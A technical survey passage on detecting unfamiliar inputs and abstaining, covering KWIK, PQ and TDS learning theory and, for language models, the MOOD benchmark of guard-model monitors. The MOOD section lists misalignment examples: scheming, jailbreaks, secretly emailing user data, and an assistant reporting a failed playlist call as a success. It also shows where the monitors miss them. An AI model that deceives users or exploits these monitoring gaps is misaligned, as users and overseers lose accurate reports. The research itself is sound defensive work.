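| Network and score | False alarms, images from other domains | False alarms, new classes from the same domain |
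|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, confidence | 51.3% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| DINOv2 after further training on the single domain, Mahalanobis distance | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2 without further training, Mahalanobis distance | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The original DINOv2 separated the domains almost perfectly, but further training to classify images from one domain raised its false-alarm rate from 1.1% to 22.3%. Yang and colleagues also observed that the effective rank fell during this training while false alarms tended to rise. The further training helped with new classes within the same domain, because it taught the network fine differences, such as those between types of tissue.

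The Mahalanobis distance produced about half as many false alarms as confidence did on images from other domains. A likely reason is that the suppressed directions still carry a faint signal. In nearly all the researchers' tests, unfamiliar images varied more in those directions than familiar ones did, and the Mahalanobis distance amplifies deviations in directions where familiar images hardly vary. The paper's theory gives conditions under which both kinds of score must fail, but the researchers describe its bounds as a diagnostic tool and do not claim they are tight.

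To supply the missing features, Yang and colleagues use the original DINOv2 as a teacher. They take its features, remove the directions that separate the known classes, and train the new network to predict what remains while it learns to classify. The teacher is not needed after training. For ResNet-50 with the Mahalanobis distance, this method lowered false alarms from 25.6% to 13.9% on other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% on new classes. Classification accuracy rose slightly on average, although it fell by 4.1 percentage points on photographs of yoga poses.

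These findings are compatible with the correlation between accuracy and detection, which comes mostly from varied collections such as ImageNet, where a network needs many features to become accurate, and from tests on new classes. In a narrow domain, a few features are enough for high accuracy, and a network can lose its sensitivity to other domains without losing accuracy on held-out familiar images. Builders can compute the effective rank from familiar images alone, and it can help them detect this loss.

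New classes within a narrow domain remain difficult to detect, even with the teacher's help. When set to catch 95% of them, the best detector in these tests also flagged about 59% of familiar images as new, and Yang and colleagues consider the problem largely unsolved.

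## What can be proved when nothing is assumed about the new inputs?

A classifier's confidence and features can be used to detect some kinds of unfamiliar image but not others, and its builders rarely know which kind it will encounter. Several theorems avoid this problem by limiting the classifier's errors on inputs from any source, provided that it may abstain (decline to answer), but they require strong assumptions about the rule that determines the correct labels.

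### When all the rules that fit agree

Suppose that a rule $f$ from a known class of rules $C$ determines the correct labels, and that the training labels contain no mistakes. Call a rule in $C$ consistent if it labels every training example correctly. A cautious classifier labels an input only when all the consistent rules agree on its label, and otherwise abstains.

This classifier never makes a mistake. The training labels come from $f$, so $f$ is one of the consistent rules. If all of them give an input the label $y$, then $f$ does too, so $y$ is correct. The proof does not depend on where the input comes from, so it holds even when an opponent picks inputs to cause errors.

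For example, a classifier might label samples of water "ice" or "liquid" by their temperature, with $C$ containing every rule of the form "liquid above $t$ degrees". The training examples are ice at −8, −5 and −2 °C and liquid at 3, 6 and 10 °C, so the thresholds consistent with them lie between −2 and 3 °C. Every consistent rule labels −40 °C "ice" and 60 °C "liquid", so the classifier gets both right, although both are far outside the range of the training data. At 1 °C the consistent rules give different labels, so the classifier abstains.

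The classifier rarely has to abstain on familiar inputs. A new sample from the same source falls into the gap only if it is the warmest ice or the coldest liquid among all $n+1$ samples. Since every order of the samples is equally likely, the probability of this is at most $2/(n+1)$, which is 29% with six training examples and 0.2% with 999. This bound doesn't apply to samples from other sources. For example, if a refrigerator keeps all its samples at a temperature inside the gap, the classifier abstains on all of them.

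*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses this trade-off between answering more inputs and answering them accurately. When the class of rules is finite, the abstention rate on familiar inputs falls quickly to zero as the training set grows.

The proof fails if the true rule is not in the class. At 150 °C, every consistent threshold gives the label "liquid", but the sample is steam. Neither label is correct for it, just as neither is correct for the aeroplane shown to a cat-dog classifier. The builders could relabel the ice "not liquid" and let $C$ contain every rule of the form "liquid between $t_1$ and $t_2$ degrees". This class contains the true rule, and the classifier no longer mislabels steam. But the consistent intervals can end anywhere above 10 °C, so the classifier now abstains on every sample warmer than 10 °C, including the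 60 °C sample it used to get right. A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule, but it makes the classifier abstain on more inputs.

The classifier can even abstain on every familiar input. If the training samples are all ice, a tiny interval around any new temperature is consistent with them, and so is a tiny interval elsewhere. The classifier therefore abstains on every new temperature, even that of ice from the same freezer. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give this as the reason for not abstaining wherever the training data leave the label open.

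### Learning by admitting ignorance

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) study a learner that can add to its training set, unlike the cautious classifier, whose training set is fixed. In this setting, called KWIK learning after the paper's title, inputs arrive one at a time, and an opponent may choose them. The learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", in which case it observes the correct output. A run fails if any prediction is more than $\varepsilon$ from the correct output. The probability of failure must be at most $\delta$, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a limit that holds for any sequence of inputs.

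For a finite class without noise, the algorithm is short:

1. Keep a list of all the rules that no observation has ruled out.
2. If all the rules on the list give the same output for the new input, predict that output.
3. Otherwise, answer "I don't know", observe the correct output, and remove every rule that got it wrong.

Each "I don't know" leads the learner to remove at least one rule, because the rules disagreed. The true rule always stays on the list, so a learner with a class of $|C|$ rules gives at most $|C|-1$ such answers, after which it is always right.

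Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict from the list of those present whether there will be a fight. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner outputs "I don't know" at most 89 times. If it memorised the outcome for each group of patrons instead, it might need to output "I don't know" 1,024 times.

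Classes with infinitely many rules can also work. If the output is a linear function of $d$ numbers, the learner can calculate the output for any input that is a weighted sum of inputs whose outputs it has observed. It therefore says "I don't know" at most $d$ times.

An agent that guesses instead can keep making the same mistake. Li and colleagues describe an agent that travels repeatedly through a network of roads with unknown costs. It takes the middle route, which costs 13, and fits a rule to the costs it observes there. The rule fits perfectly but predicts a cost of 14 for the top route, which really costs 12, so the agent never tries that route or discovers its error. A KWIK learner recognises that its observations do not determine the cost of the top route, and can try it.

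Richer classes are much harder to learn. Even the temperature thresholds are impossible to learn this way if temperatures can take any value, because the opponent always picks a temperature inside the gap, and each correct answer narrows the gap without closing it.

The ban on mistakes can force a learner to answer "I don't know" very often, as happens with conjunctions, which are rules such as "true if conditions 2, 5 and 7 all hold". With 40 conditions to choose from, a learner that guesses "false" when in doubt makes at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" about a million times (on the order of $2^{20}$), because each "false" it observes may rule out very few conjunctions.

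The learner needs more examples when observations are noisy. To estimate the probability that a biased coin lands on heads to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, it needs 185 tosses before its first prediction. For linear functions, noise raises the known limit from $d$ to about $d^3/\varepsilon^4$. Li and colleagues left open how to handle a true rule outside the class. *Reliable prediction*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, describes the same method with 100 experts in place of rules. It notes that researchers have found it hard to prove KWIK results for anything more complex than a small set of experts or linear predictors.

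### Using the new inputs without their labels

Abstaining less often becomes possible if the learner can examine a batch of new inputs, without their labels, before it decides where to abstain. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call this PQ learning, after the training distribution $P$ and the distribution $Q$ of the new inputs. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled ones from $Q$. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which $h$ may answer. For any $P$ and $Q$, and any true rule $f$ in the class, the following must both hold with probability at least $1-\delta$:

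$$P_{x\sim Q}\big[x\in S\ \text{and}\ h(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon,\qquad P_{x\sim P}\big[x\notin S\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

The case in which the cautious classifier failed shows why the batch helps. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 temperatures, all labelled "not liquid", and the true rule is some interval. The interval cannot contain a training temperature, so it must lie in a gap between two neighbouring ones. In a batch of 1,000 new samples, sixty fall in one gap, and no other gap holds more than ten. The learner abstains on those sixty and labels the rest "not liquid". Whichever gap contains the true interval, the learner makes at most ten mistakes.

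Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works for any class with a finite VC dimension $d$, a measure of the class's flexibility:

1. Train a classifier $h$ from the class that labels all the training examples correctly.
2. Find the rule $c$ in the class with the highest value of the following difference: the share of the batch on which $h$ still answers and $c$ contradicts it, minus $n+1$ times the share of training examples on which $c$ contradicts $h$.
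3. If this value is at most $\varepsilon$, stop. Otherwise, abstain from now on wherever $c$ and $h$ disagree, and return to step 2.

Detectron, which trains neural networks to contradict a classifier on a new batch, is very similar.

Rejectron makes few errors because the true rule $f$ is one of the candidates in step 2 and agrees with $h$ on every training example. If $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, $f$ would disagree with it there, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

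Rejectron also rarely abstains on familiar inputs. A candidate that contradicts $h$ on even one training example incurs a penalty of $(n+1)/n$, which is more than it can gain from the whole batch, so Rejectron never abstains on a training example. Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, and a short list of rules describes the set $S$. By an argument like the one for choosing among many classifiers with a held-out set, such a simple set is very unlikely to contain all $n$ training examples and still exclude many new inputs from $P$.

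The resulting limits are $2\varepsilon^*$ for errors on $Q$ and $\varepsilon^*$ for abstentions on $P$, where

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For intervals, $d$ is 2. With 10,000 examples of each kind, the errors are at most 26% and the abstentions at most 13%, with 95% confidence. With a million of each, the limits fall to 3.1% and 1.5%. Ordinary learning, where the source doesn't change, needs far fewer examples because its error falls roughly as $d/n$ rather than $\sqrt{d/n}$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no PQ learner can avoid the slower rate.

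The definition limits abstentions only on the training distribution, because no limit can hold for every $Q$. If all the new inputs come from a region where the training data settle nothing, the learner has to abstain on all of them. But the limit on $P$ does restrict abstentions on $Q$ to the extent that the two are similar:

$$P_{x\sim Q}[x\notin S]\;\le\;P_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

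where TV is the total variation distance. The reason is that one can produce a draw from $Q$ by drawing from $P$ and then changing the result with probability $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. If 70% of new images come from the pet website and 30% are cartoons, the distance is 30%, and a learner that abstains on 1% of pet photographs abstains on at most 31% of the new images.

The limit on errors applies to wrong answers as a share of all new inputs, including those on which the learner abstains. If the learner abstains on 99% of the new inputs, it can be wrong about all the others and still meet a limit of 1%.

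Rejectron works even against an opponent who knows the classifier. The opponent can find one image that $h$ gets wrong and submit it thousands of times. A detector that judges each image separately will accept all the copies if it accepts one. Rejectron uses the whole batch, so a rule that labels the repeated image differently from $h$ scores highly in step 2. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version, which needs no training labels, on handwritten letters. They trained on lower-case letters, then added either repeated misclassified images or capitals to the test inputs. The method abstained mostly on these additions and was highly accurate on the rest.

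Kalai and Kanade consider a variant in which an error costs 1 and an abstention costs a fixed amount $\alpha$. Their algorithm chooses the abstentions that minimise the highest cost any consistent rule could lead to. The expected cost per input is at most

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, 30% cartoons, $d=2$ and 10,000 examples, this is 0.036, of which 0.03 comes from abstaining on the cartoons. The second term falls at the faster rate of ordinary learning. That rate does not contradict the lower bound for PQ learning, because the new definition does not separately limit abstentions on inputs from $P$.

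### Finding the contradictions takes time

Step 2 of Rejectron requires finding the rule that best fits a set of artificial labels, even if no rule in the class fits them perfectly. This problem is NP-hard for many simple classes, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

A learner cannot always decide where to abstain by training a classifier from the same class to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives a four-point counterexample. Let the rules be straight lines through the origin, with one label on each side. The training inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the batch also contains (0, 1) and (0, −1). The training labels don't determine the labels of the two added points, so the learner has to abstain on them. But no line through the origin has (1, 0) and (−1, 0) on the same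 side, so none can separate the training inputs from the new ones.

Kalai and Kanade solve this by first dividing the inputs by the label that $h$ gives them. If $h$ labels (1, 0) and (0, 1) positive, a line through the origin can separate them, and the learner abstains on (0, 1). It treats the inputs that $h$ labels negative in the same way. This method needs only a learner that can cope with noise in one of the two labels, which is easier than step 2 of Rejectron. They prove that PQ learning is exactly as hard as learning with this one-sided noise.

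Even so, PQ learning can be much harder than ordinary learning. For example, conjunctions are easy to learn when the training and test inputs come from the same source, but a fast PQ learner for them would also give a fast ordinary learner for DNF formulas, which are lists of alternatives that each require several conditions. Researchers have looked for a fast DNF learner for decades without finding one.

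### Accepting or rejecting a whole source

In testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, the learner only has to make one decision for the whole batch. It either rejects the new source or accepts it and returns a classifier whose error there is at most $\varepsilon$. It must accept if the new source is the same as the training distribution. If 30% of a batch are cartoons, a TDS learner may reject the whole batch, including the pet photographs, whereas a PQ learner must still classify nearly all of the photographs. A TDS learner may also accept a very different source if it can show that its classifier has low error there.

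Researchers introduced the model in 2024 to get faster algorithms, and they succeeded for training data with a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. However, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) points out that the early algorithms could reject a source even when it differed from the training distribution by much less than the permitted error. The paper gives learners that tolerate moderate shifts, along with the first efficient PQ learners for several basic classes, again assuming a convenient training distribution.

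Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that making one decision for the whole batch is no easier than deciding for each input, unless one assumes something about the training distribution. They show how to turn any TDS learner into a PQ learner with only a moderate increase in computing time.

If the TDS learner accepts the batch, its classifier already has a low error on the new source, and the PQ learner never needs to abstain. If it rejects the batch, its decisions can help distinguish old inputs from new ones. Suppose it uses 1,000 unlabelled inputs and rejects 95% of the time when they come from the new source, but only 5% of the time when they come from the old one. If the old inputs are replaced with new ones, one at a time, the rejection rate rises by 90 percentage points over 1,000 replacements,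 so at least one replacement raises it by at least 0.09 points. At that step, the learner's decision gives a very weak test of whether a single input is old or new.

Klivans and colleagues combine many such tests to divide the input space into regions. In some regions, the TDS learner accepts, and its classifier can label the inputs. In others, nearly all inputs are new, and the PQ learner abstains. In the rest, nearly all inputs are old, and new inputs are so rare that any answer is acceptable.

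The equivalence means that TDS learning is as hard as PQ learning for basic classes such as halfspaces, which split the input space along a flat surface. Learning halfspaces becomes practical for any training distribution if the learner can choose points and request their labels before the new inputs arrive. The learner can then locate the surface accurately and abstain only on inputs near it.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes a convenient training distribution. Its algorithm first trains a classifier, then compares the averages of simple polynomials of the input between the old and new sources, separately for each label the classifier gives. If a polynomial has a much larger average on the new source, its extreme values must occur mainly among new inputs. The algorithm abstains on the inputs with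 those extreme values and repeats the comparison. Each step removes far more of the new inputs than of the old ones, so the algorithm abstains on few familiar inputs.

The method only requires that no average on the new source exceed the old one by more than a certain factor, because the averages can differ even when the new inputs are familiar. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the new ones are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the classifier answers "yes" for positive numbers. It answers "yes" to half of the old inputs and all of the new ones, so the factor is 2 in this case. The new inputs are still familiar, and a PQ learner has to accept almost all of them. For DNF formulas with $s$ alternatives and $d$ yes-or-no inputs, all equally likely in training, the running time falls from about $d^{\sqrt{s}}$ to about $d^{(\log s)^2}$, leaving out constants and smaller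 factors in the exponents.

Both results concern how fast one can learn. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, asks how low an error to demand when no rule in the class is perfect. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest combined error, summed over the old and new sources, that a single rule in the class can achieve. Earlier TDS learners could guarantee an error of about $\lambda$ plus the best rule's error on the old source. If the best rule errs on 5% of inputs and the source has not changed, $\lambda$ is 10%, and these learners could only guarantee an error of about 15%.

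Stavropoulos proposes that a classifier $h$ should have a low value of

$$M=\max_{g\in C}\Big(P_{\text{new}}\big[h(x)\neq g(x)\big]-P_{\text{train}}\big[g(x)\neq y\big]\Big).$$

The learner can estimate $M$ without labels from the new source. A low value means that $h$ rarely contradicts any rule $g$ on new inputs by more than $g$'s own error in training. Let $g^*$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$. The classifier $h$ can be wrong only where it disagrees with $g^*$ or where $g^*$ is wrong, so

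$$P_{\text{new}}[h\neq y]\le P_{\text{new}}[h\neq g^*]+P_{\text{new}}[g^*\neq y]\le M+P_{\text{train}}[g^*\neq y]+P_{\text{new}}[g^*\neq y]=M+\lambda.$$

The classifier trained on bright dogs and dark cats fails this test, as it should. The brightness rule and the shape rule disagree on every image in a batch of dark dogs and bright cats, so any classifier must disagree with one of them on at least half the batch. Neither rule makes errors in training, so $M$ is at least 50%, and the learner has to reject the batch. A low $M$ does not ensure a low error, because $\lambda$ may still be high, and nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without labels from the new source.

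### When unfamiliar inputs cannot be recognised

PQ and TDS learners are designed to avoid errors, and they first examine a sample of the new inputs. An ordinary OOD detector has a harder task, because it has to recognise where an input came from after training on familiar inputs alone.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which continues 2022 work by Zhen Fang and colleagues, examines when out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is learnable. It is learnable if a single procedure, given enough familiar examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best detector in its class for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. If all pairs are allowed, no procedure can do this unless the class offers only one way to divide inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. The difficulty arises when the two distributions overlap, so that both can produce the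 same inputs.

Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar inputs lie between 1 and 2, the best detector accepts everything up to 1 and makes no mistakes. If they lie between 0 and 0.1, the best detector flags everything in that range, which causes false alarms on 10% of the familiar inputs, or 5% of all inputs. Accepting the range would mean missing every unfamiliar input, an error of 50%. The training data are the same in both cases, so the detector cannot learn from any amount of training whether to flag an input of 0.05.

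A PQ learner has an advantage in the second world because it can see from the batch that the new inputs are concentrated below 0.1. It also doesn't have to flag them if the training data determine their labels.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can remain unlearnable even when no input can come from both the familiar and the unfamiliar distribution and the number of training examples is allowed to depend on those distributions. It also gives conditions that make detection possible. One is that unfamiliar inputs always lie at least some fixed distance from the region of familiar ones. Another is that the familiar region is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its points.

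If a fixed distance separates the familiar and unfamiliar regions, a detector can flag every input that is too far from all training examples, and its false alarms disappear once the examples fill the familiar region. This is of little use for images, because filling the region would take too many examples. Even in ten dimensions, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has ten billion points, and images have thousands of dimensions.

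### Asking for help before a catastrophe

Many learning algorithms try every option and learn from the bad results, but this approach fails if a single mistake is irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. In each round, the learner's action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe, and its chance of avoiding one in every round is the product of these probabilities. A learner that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

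One necessary assumption is that similar situations call for similar actions. Specifically, if the learner copies what the mentor would do in a nearby situation, its safety falls by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. This assumption alone is not enough, because in general a learner still either keeps asking the mentor for help in a fixed share of the rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

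The result changes if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn in a setting with no risk of catastrophe. Then there is an algorithm whose share of rounds spent asking for help approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, as does the gap between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's. The algorithm treats a situation as unfamiliar, and asks for help, when it is far from every earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take.

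This guarantee covers classes that KWIK learning cannot handle, because a small error now reduces safety only slightly. For example, it covers the temperature thresholds if the inputs are not too concentrated in a tiny range. But the learner ends up only about as safe as its mentor, and in a high-dimensional space it may take a very long time before most new situations are close to an old one.

### From the theorems to deployed networks

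Nearly all these results assume a known class of rules that is small enough for the training data to eliminate most of it. The neural network that memorised random labels for 50,000 images could presumably have fitted any other labels just as well. If so, its VC dimension is at least 50,000, and with 50,000 training images, Rejectron's $\varepsilon^*$ is about 960%. The algorithm would also abstain on almost every new image, familiar or not, because it would find a network that fits all the training images but contradicts $h$ on almost all the new ones. Detectron avoids this by stopping the training early, but Rejectron's theorem does not cover early stopping.

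Noiseless labels are also rare. If someone mislabels the 3 °C sample "ice", the consistent thresholds lie between 3 and 6 and all label 1 °C "ice", so the cautious classifier gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, show that with noise a classifier can still match the best rule in its class wherever it answers, and that under suitable conditions it abstains less and less as the training set grows. Their method is too slow to compute exactly, so they approximate it. For PQ learning, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best available rule errs on a share $\eta$ of both sources, errors and abstentions together can't in general fall below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. If $\eta$ is 1%, they can thus total on the order of 10%.

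PQ and TDS learners also need a large batch of new inputs before they answer. A hospital with a single unusual scan has no such batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a website could classify images immediately and run the check daily, so that people can review the suspicious images afterwards. This would catch a new kind of forbidden image, but only after some users had seen it.

Computing time is the remaining obstacle, even for neural networks. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient TDS learners for networks, with almost no assumptions about the new source. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, the running time is polynomial if the training data are bounded and satisfy a further technical condition. For a broader class of networks with more layers, the running time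 is exponential, and the exponent doubles with every added layer. The algorithm fits its own predictor by a form of polynomial regression, and the guarantee applies only to that predictor, so it does not certify a network that someone has already trained.

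## Does the approach work for language models and agents?

Even naming the source of the training data is harder for a language model than for a cat-dog classifier. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in text drawn from much of the web. Several further stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant using example conversations, human ratings and reinforcement learning. Each stage has its own distribution, and most developers don't publish the data, so outsiders often cannot check whether an input resembles any of it.

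### Familiar from which stage, and for which behaviour?

A conversation can be familiar to a language model from one stage of training but not from another. For example, pre-training probably included stories about employees who cover up their mistakes, since the web has plenty of them, but post-training may not have included any examples of how an assistant should report a software failure.

The held-out error from pre-training measures how well the model predicts web text. A low error does not limit how often the model lies, because predicting web text well includes predicting the lies in it. To apply the reasoning of the earlier sections to a behaviour such as lying, someone must first decide which outputs count as errors and then measure how often they occur on a known distribution.

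Agents add a further complication because their actions affect their later inputs. One wrong turn can take a robot to a place it never reached in training, even if the building hasn't changed. The bounds on held-out error also require independent inputs, but an agent's successive inputs are far from independent.

### A benchmark that leaves failures out on purpose

Developers often run a language model alongside a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests how well guard models recognise kinds of misbehaviour that their training data did not cover. Existing guard models were trained on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own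 guard models on a restricted dataset and tested them on failures they had excluded from it. They call the benchmark MOOD, for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution".

The restricted set has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from a public collection, and a language model wrote the responses with instructions to be harmful to a specified degree. A second model judged how harmful each response actually was, which determined whether it was labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The monitors could also use about 534,000 general instruction-following examples.

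The pre-training data already included failures like those in the test sets. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a guard model learns in post-training which behaviour counts as safe. They also used a language model to check samples of the training data for each failure. It flagged matches in 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations for one test set, "controlling", and in less than 3% for the others. They attribute most of these matches to the checking model's mistakes. But the guard models performed best on "controlling", so it may be closer to the training data than the other sets are.

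They combined the guard model with two detectors. One measures perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on the safe conversations finds the tokens of a new conversation improbable. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the guard model's internal features for safe conversations. The combined score is

$$S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x),$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest weight that does not reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations. This choice uses no examples of the new failures. Every threshold allows false alarms on 1% of safe, familiar conversations.

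The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that the monitors flagged when built on Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model from Google.

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling: advice that subtly leads users to harm themselves | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
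| Extreme sycophancy: lavish flattery instead of honest answers | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks: harmful requests in disguise, for example in a cipher | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming: written reasoning that contains a hidden harmful plan | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use: for example, secretly emailing a user's data | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Deception about tools: for example, reporting a failed action as a success | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
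| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

Averaged over the seven unfamiliar kinds, detection rose from 31.3% to 39.2% with both detectors. Feng and colleagues report higher figures of 38.8% and 45.7% because their average includes the familiar kinds. Under a stricter limit of 0.5% false alarms, their average rose by less than two percentage points.

An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one because the five models' outputs were highly correlated. The researchers also asked instruction-following models to rate how well each conversation complied with written rules. For five of the six models, these ratings detected nothing at the 1% level, presumably because the models also gave some safe conversations the worst possible rating.

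The researchers claim that adding OOD detection helps more than making the guard model 20 times larger. This holds for the Qwen2.5 models, where the smallest guard model with both detectors averaged 36.7% and the largest one alone averaged 36.0%. For the Gemma models, the figures were 34.8% and 40.4%, so the claim doesn't hold. The detectors also barely helped the largest Gemma model, which the researchers suspect they trained with unsuitable settings.

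### The playlist that was never created

Feng and colleagues explain their idea with an assistant that can call functions, which are programs that do tasks such as creating a playlist. In their training data, function calls always succeed and the conversations are labelled safe. In one test conversation, a user asks for a playlist called "Gym Beats", the function returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. A guard model that has learned to treat function calls as safe will accept this conversation. An OOD detector should flag the error message as unfamiliar.

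In practice, the methods rarely flagged this type of deception. The best combination in the table flagged 2.7% of the conversations containing it, and no method exceeded 5.3% with any of the six models. The guard model on its own flagged 0.6%, which is less than the share of safe conversations it flagged by mistake.

Perplexity fails here because it averages over the whole conversation. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens with an average surprise of 2 bits each. If ten of those tokens are an error message with 10 bits each, the average rises only to 2.4. Flattery that raises half the tokens to 4 bits moves the average more, to 3. The lie may not raise the average at all, since "your playlist is ready" is what one would expect after a function call.

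The Mahalanobis distance depends on what the guard model's features retain. When Feng and colleagues plotted the features of a larger model, familiar conversations lay mainly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Many unfamiliar conversations lay close to the same line, and the detector helped most with those farther from it. The researchers suggest that the model had discarded distinctions that were irrelevant in training, much as the networks trained on a single kind of image did.

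Further training had made detection worse for DINOv2 on images from other domains, but it did not do so for the guard model. When combined with the guard model's score, features from the pre-trained language model detected 32.1% of the unfamiliar failures on average, while the guard model's own features detected 38.1%.

### Swahili and other harmless surprises

MOOD also contains 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% with perplexity and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance. The same Mahalanobis detector missed more than 97% of the deceptive reports about tools, even though their dishonesty was also unfamiliar.

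Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut these false alarms to 7.6% and left the detection of failures unchanged. Feng and colleagues therefore propose that developers review surprising inputs and add the harmless ones to the training data. This takes little effort once someone has noticed the problem, but the 20 conversations fix the problem for only one language, and a reviewer must be able to tell that each conversation is harmless.

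Developers could also train the guard model on more kinds of failure. Adding the examples of hidden tool use raised detection of the other type of deception about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, far more than any OOD detector achieved. But the two sets of examples are similar, so this may not count as generalisation to something new.

To separate the value of variety from the value of similar examples, the researchers compared two ways of using six of the failure sets to detect the seventh. In the first, they trained six guard models, each with one additional set, and counted every conversation that at least one model flagged. In the second, they trained a single guard model on all six sets. The single model did much better on scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool use (40.7% against 23.5%), but worse on jailbreaks (61.2% against 68.6%) and about the same on most others. They conclude that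 variety helps only with some failures. The comparison may understate the benefit of variety, because each of the six separate models can wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%.

### Reward models in other languages

A reward model scores how well a response matches what people prefer. Developers use reward models to train language models and sometimes to assess their answers afterwards. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward model gave the higher score to the summary that people preferred in each pair. They then translated the original texts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both from English into French, Spanish and German.

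| Prompts | Responses | Correct choices | Gap between confidence and accuracy | AUROC for detecting the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.631 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.728 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.771 |

The premise that a model is reliable on familiar inputs is weak here, since the reward model chose wrongly for 28% of the familiar pairs. Errors were only about 1.2 times as likely on translated pairs as on familiar ones, compared with 25 times as likely on unfamiliar images in the cat-dog example. Even observing the reward model's errors directly would therefore reveal little about whether a pair was familiar.

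The detector in the last column computes the energy score from the two rewards instead of the logits. For rewards of 2 and 1 the energy is −2.3, and for rewards of −2 and −3 it is 1.7, so the second pair counts as less familiar. Two poor summaries of an ordinary English text could therefore look unfamiliar only because both deserve low rewards.

LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced random words in the responses. With light damage, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. With heavy damage, its confidence fell too, and matched its accuracy even better than on undamaged text. Confidence was therefore most misleading for slightly damaged responses. The researchers caution that people's original preferences may not apply to badly damaged text. They suspect that the translations had a fairly mild effect because pre-training had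 included many languages. The results come from one reward model and one collection of summaries, and today's much larger models may behave differently.

### Probabilities that rank answers but overstate them

A language model's confidence on a multiple-choice question is the highest probability it gives to "A", "B", "C" or "D" as the next token. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes a 2025 study of these probabilities that he did with Nguyen and Trinh. They found that pre-trained models are well calibrated on such questions and that post-training destroys the calibration, but that the probabilities still help predict which answers are correct.

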